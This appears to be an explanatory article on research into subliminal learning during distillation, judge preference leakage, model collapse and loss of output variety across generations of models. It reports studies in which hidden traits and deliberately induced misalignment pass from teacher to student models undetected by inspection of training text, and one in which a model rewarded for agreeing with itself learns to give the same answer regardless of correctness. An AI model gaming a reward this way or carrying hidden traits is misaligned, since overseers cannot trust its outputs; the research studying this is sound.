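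But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the student trained on 500,000 different sequences. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times transferred it much less effectively with the larger add-ons. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small add-on or a large dataset favours simple changes to the model over memorising the examples, and that a preference for cats may be one such change.

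This makes the result harder to dismiss as an artifact of the experimental setup, since fully fine-tuning a model on hundreds of thousands of examples is ordinary post-training. The experiment's data is much less typical, because one teacher with one exaggerated preference wrote all 500,000 number sequences, while Olmo 3's 2.3 million examples cover many subjects and come from several sources. Mixing teachers would presumably dilute a trait that only one of them has.

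Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show an inherited trait only in the context used in training. They fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt, which states the model's name and maker. The best student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, not much above the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results don't contradict this finding. A developer who tests a student in a different context from its training could miss a trait that users later see.

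Most demonstrations need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this largely to noise, because each number in the data is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities. In its experiments, new replies to old prompts helped as much as new prompts. A student trained directly on the probabilities avoids most of that noise and can learn a trait from far less text.

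### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's numbers didn't pass the trait to a Qwen student. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and that a small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the student's training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

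$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step made the teacher better at naming owls, the student's step tends to do the same for the student or has no effect, even if the inputs are number lists. The argument fails when the models start from different weights, because the same change would then affect each model differently.

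The proof covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave it ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning, and trained the teacher on the digits alone. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits without having trained on any. The researchers then repeated the training, but removed the part of each update that improved digit recognition. The student copied the meaningless outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, which is chance.

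The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an owl-loving teacher that only received an instruction, since its weights never changed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and that fine-tuning builds this vector into the student. Traits that such a vector couldn't produce, including a love of raccoons, did not transfer. This explanation may not extend to skills, because the best vector that Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached only 48.8%, well below their best student.

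Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary or only helpful. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary, because number patterns can pass on a preference only if the student's weights link the two in the same way as the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table gives their results for students trained on a teacher's numbers.

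| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The increase is in the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. The teacher and student therefore don't strictly need a shared starting point, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that their general language ability suffered.

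In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token. Here, by contrast, students acquired the preference about as well from an unrelated teacher as from one that shared their base model. Much of this transfer is overt, because a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text about something else, and the student can learn the preference directly. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

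### What this means for teachers from the same family

Specialist merging meets the shared-start condition almost exactly, because the specialists usually begin as copies of the student or of its base model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested the risk most closely in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then used each model to teach a student that started from the same aligned model, using harmless prompts. In one condition, the student wrote every response and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token the student chose. Some developers use this single-token scoring in merging.

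The students still became misaligned, more so than students trained by SFT on the teacher's text. The prompts controlled how much misalignment the students picked up, and the teacher determined where it appeared. An aligned teacher could also restore a misaligned student's alignment. Askin and colleagues deliberately made their teachers harmful, so the experiment shows that specialist merging can spread a serious fault but not how often real specialists have one. A developer who checks only the student's training text would miss the fault, because the teacher didn't write any of it.

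Models in the same family can start from different weights. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B-A22B must have, because they have different numbers of weights. DeepSeek's R1 and the checkpoint that generated its reasoning examples both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base. Olmo 3 and QwQ-32B don't share a starting model, so Olmo 3 is unlikely to pick up a preference hidden in numbers generated by QwQ.

Ordinary sentences, however, can carry faint traces of meaning even between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which a teacher with a strong preference for the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed every mention of the country and used a judge model to delete even subtle signs of the preference, but students from other model families still acquired it. Later analysis found that people and judge models could often identify the preference by reading the remaining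 answers. Using a teacher from another developer therefore reduces the risk from patterns that only a related model can decode, but not the risk from hints that any model can learn.

### Judges that favour their own students

A student can also take on features that its teacher rewards when acting as a judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, using each as both teacher and judge. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started with versions that had only been pretrained, so that earlier instruction training on another model's answers wouldn't affect the results. Each judge then compared pairs of students on two sets of test questions.

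The researchers measured the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40% (invented numbers). The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this result and the corresponding one for Gemini's student.

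| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may reward similar answers, in which case neither would favour its own student over the other's. The main comparison also has no human judgments for reference, so it shows that the judges' ratings differ in favour of their own students, but not which judge is more accurate.

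The bias increased with the share of the related teacher's text in the training data. This setting resembles actual pipelines quite closely, because developers often use one strong model both to write answers and to evaluate the result. If a developer fine-tunes a model on GPT-4o's answers and its win rate rises with GPT-4o as the judge, part of the gain may come from the model's resemblance to GPT-4o. In a successor loop, where such judgments select the next model's training data, these shared habits would gain an advantage in every generation.

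### Model collapse

The best-known experiment on repeated training is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They identify three kinds of error that can build up when each model learns from the previous model's outputs:

- Sampling error occurs because a dataset is finite. A rare kind of output may be missing from it by chance.
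- Approximation error occurs when the model can't represent the data accurately. A single bell curve fitted to people's heights in a group of toddlers and adults would put many people at heights that hardly anyone in the group has.
- Fitting error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

The next model learns to match the result of all three. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations also produce outputs that were not in the original data.

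The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. With no original data after the first round, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about old church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

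Developers do train models on their predecessors' outputs, but this experiment otherwise differs greatly from the documented loops. It used one small model, with no selection and no new prompts from users. It also generated text with beam search, which favours high-probability sequences and so removes variety faster than ordinary sampling. The experiment therefore demonstrates well how errors build up, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a pipeline like Llama 3's.

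### Keeping old data and checking new data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that the collapse experiments usually throw old data away. They compared replacing the dataset in each generation with adding the new outputs to everything collected so far. For linear regression, they proved that the test error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced. If $c$ is the error after one generation, replacement gives $nc$ after $n$ generations, while accumulation gives at most

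$$c\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx 1.64\,c$$

After ten generations, replacing the old data with synthetic data each time has multiplied the error by ten, while adding synthetic data to the old data has multiplied it by at most 1.55. Accumulation adds less error each generation because each new set of errors is a smaller part of a growing dataset. In small language models trained on children's stories, test loss likewise worsened with replacement but not with accumulation.

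The accumulation setting matches what developers do when they keep their human data and add to it. But few fine-tuning datasets grow by a full copy in every generation, and a new teacher's answers often replace the old ones. Test loss also averages over all the text, so it would hardly change if the model lost something that makes up one part in 10,000 of that text.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) instead studied the effect of selecting which model outputs to train on. They trained one set of models to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, where a program can check the result, and another to summarise news articles. Training on unselected outputs made the students worse at both tasks. Selecting outputs with a verifier prevented the decline, even when the verifier made mistakes, as long as it separated good examples from bad ones well enough.

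This is much closer to post-training, where unit tests, answer keys and reward models serve as verifiers. But the experiments measured only accuracy on eigenvalues and the overlap between generated and reference summaries. A student could score well on both while using fewer methods or less varied sentences.

### A behaviour found once in 10,000 outputs

A sample of 10,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of missing an unusual but valid behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. For a sample of $N$ outputs, the chance is

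$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^N\approx e^{-N/10{,}000}$$

With 100,000 outputs, the probability of losing the behaviour by chance in one generation falls to about 0.005%.

A larger sample can't correct a biased filter. If the filter accepts the unusual output half as often as others, that output's share falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000 after one generation, 1 in 80,000 after three and 1 in 10 million after ten. The decline is the same whether the developer keeps 100,000 outputs or 100 million.

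The table combines both effects, on the assumption that each student reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly and trains on nothing else.

| Outputs kept in each generation | Filter | Chance the behaviour is gone after three generations | Average share after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Neutral | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | Neutral | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | Accepts it half as often | 41% | 1 in 80,000 |
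| 1,000,000 | Accepts it half as often | 0.01% | 1 in 80,000 |

With a neutral filter, the average stays the same because increases in the behaviour in some runs offset its disappearance in others. A real student may still produce something it never saw in fine-tuning, since it also learned from pretraining. It may also produce a rare behaviour less often than it appears in its data. The filter's bias could be unintentional. For example, a unit test with a strict time limit might reject half of the correct programs that use an unfamiliar but slower algorithm.

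### Experiments closer to post-training

Repeated preference training can improve scores for several rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, grade them itself, and train on pairs of good and bad answers. The new model then did the same for the next round. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and the answers more than doubled in length. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers became more alike.

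In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) put models through repeated fine-tuning and preference training on mathematics and other problems with known answers. The models became more accurate on the first attempt, but their solutions became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. They were much smaller than frontier models and trained on a narrow range of tasks, though the process of sampling, checking and retraining is close to rejection sampling as developers use it.

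If training continues for long, the check has to come from outside the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. With longer training, the model learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right, and its accuracy collapsed. Phi-4's developers also used majority votes, but to filter a fixed dataset, so a student could not learn to exploit the vote over thousands of steps.

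RL with correct answers avoids that failure but can still narrow the range of solutions a model can find. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training reduces its success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 12%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models often did better when given many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, let the student solve problems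 that its base model hadn't. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that RL can also do this if it runs longer, covers more kinds of task and limits how far the model drifts. Whether RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore seems to depend on how the training is done.

The most relevant results on distillation cover a single generation. Reverse KL penalizes a student only slightly for dropping rare continuations, and in one experiment with a stronger outside teacher, the student collapsed. Wang and colleagues found that students distilled on narrow mathematics data did worse on hard competition problems. They also ran a more controlled test. They pretrained a small model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, used RL to make a teacher that could handle 11 to 14, and distilled it into a student that started from the same pretrained model. The student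 kept 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations. It kept only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had trained on, so testing only the trained lengths would have missed most of the loss.

Wang and colleagues reduced the damage to their larger students by also training them to preserve the original model's behaviour. The students' scores rose on five of eight tests outside the training range and fell only slightly inside it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar benefit in keeping old data. All these tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the students use as many methods as the original model did.

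Experiments that run for several generations mostly use older or smaller models, like the GPT-2 models that learned from one another's medical reports. For larger models, researchers have measured variety before and after post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the published stages of Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model on creative writing. A score for how much its texts differ in meaning fell from about 45% for the base model to 21% after SFT and 11% after preference training. When the researchers asked the finished model for several texts together with their probabilities, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

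The variety was still partly present in the model, but an ordinary request didn't bring it out. If a developer uses ordinary requests to generate the next model's training data, the student learns from the narrow outputs and may never learn the variety its teacher could have produced. Tülu 3's training mixed several teachers with human-written prompts, so this experiment is a better guide to current post-training than the Wikipedia experiment, although it covers only one generation.

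### Is collapse an outdated worry?

Lambert describes collapse as mostly a failure of single models that train on their own unfiltered outputs. The replies to Shumailov and colleagues partly support him about severe collapse. Test loss stopped getting worse when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the old data, and a good enough verifier prevented the decline in the two tasks that Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues studied. But keeping real data doesn't always stop the decline. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) kept a fixed set of real images in the training data, and their image generators still deteriorated, though more slowly. Developers have nevertheless kept raising their models' scores on most benchmarks while training heavily on synthetic data.

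Those benchmarks can't rule out the slower loss of rare behaviour. A test with 500 questions is very unlikely to require something that a model does once in 10,000 outputs. Correctness checks can also miss this loss, because they give the hundredth copy of a standard proof the same score as the only copy of an unusual one. Even pass@k with 128 attempts mainly detects solutions that occur at least once in several hundred attempts, and only for problems with known answers.

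The safeguards that Lambert lists also protect rare behaviour to different degrees. Human data helps if it contains the behaviour. A web crawl is likely to contain a minority dialect, for example, but 10,000 human preference ratings are much less likely to. Using several teachers helps if at least one still has the behaviour and the developer samples that teacher enough. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of common answers but doesn't restore missing ones. To learn how a quality filter affects the behaviour, a developer has to compare how often it occurs before and after filtering.
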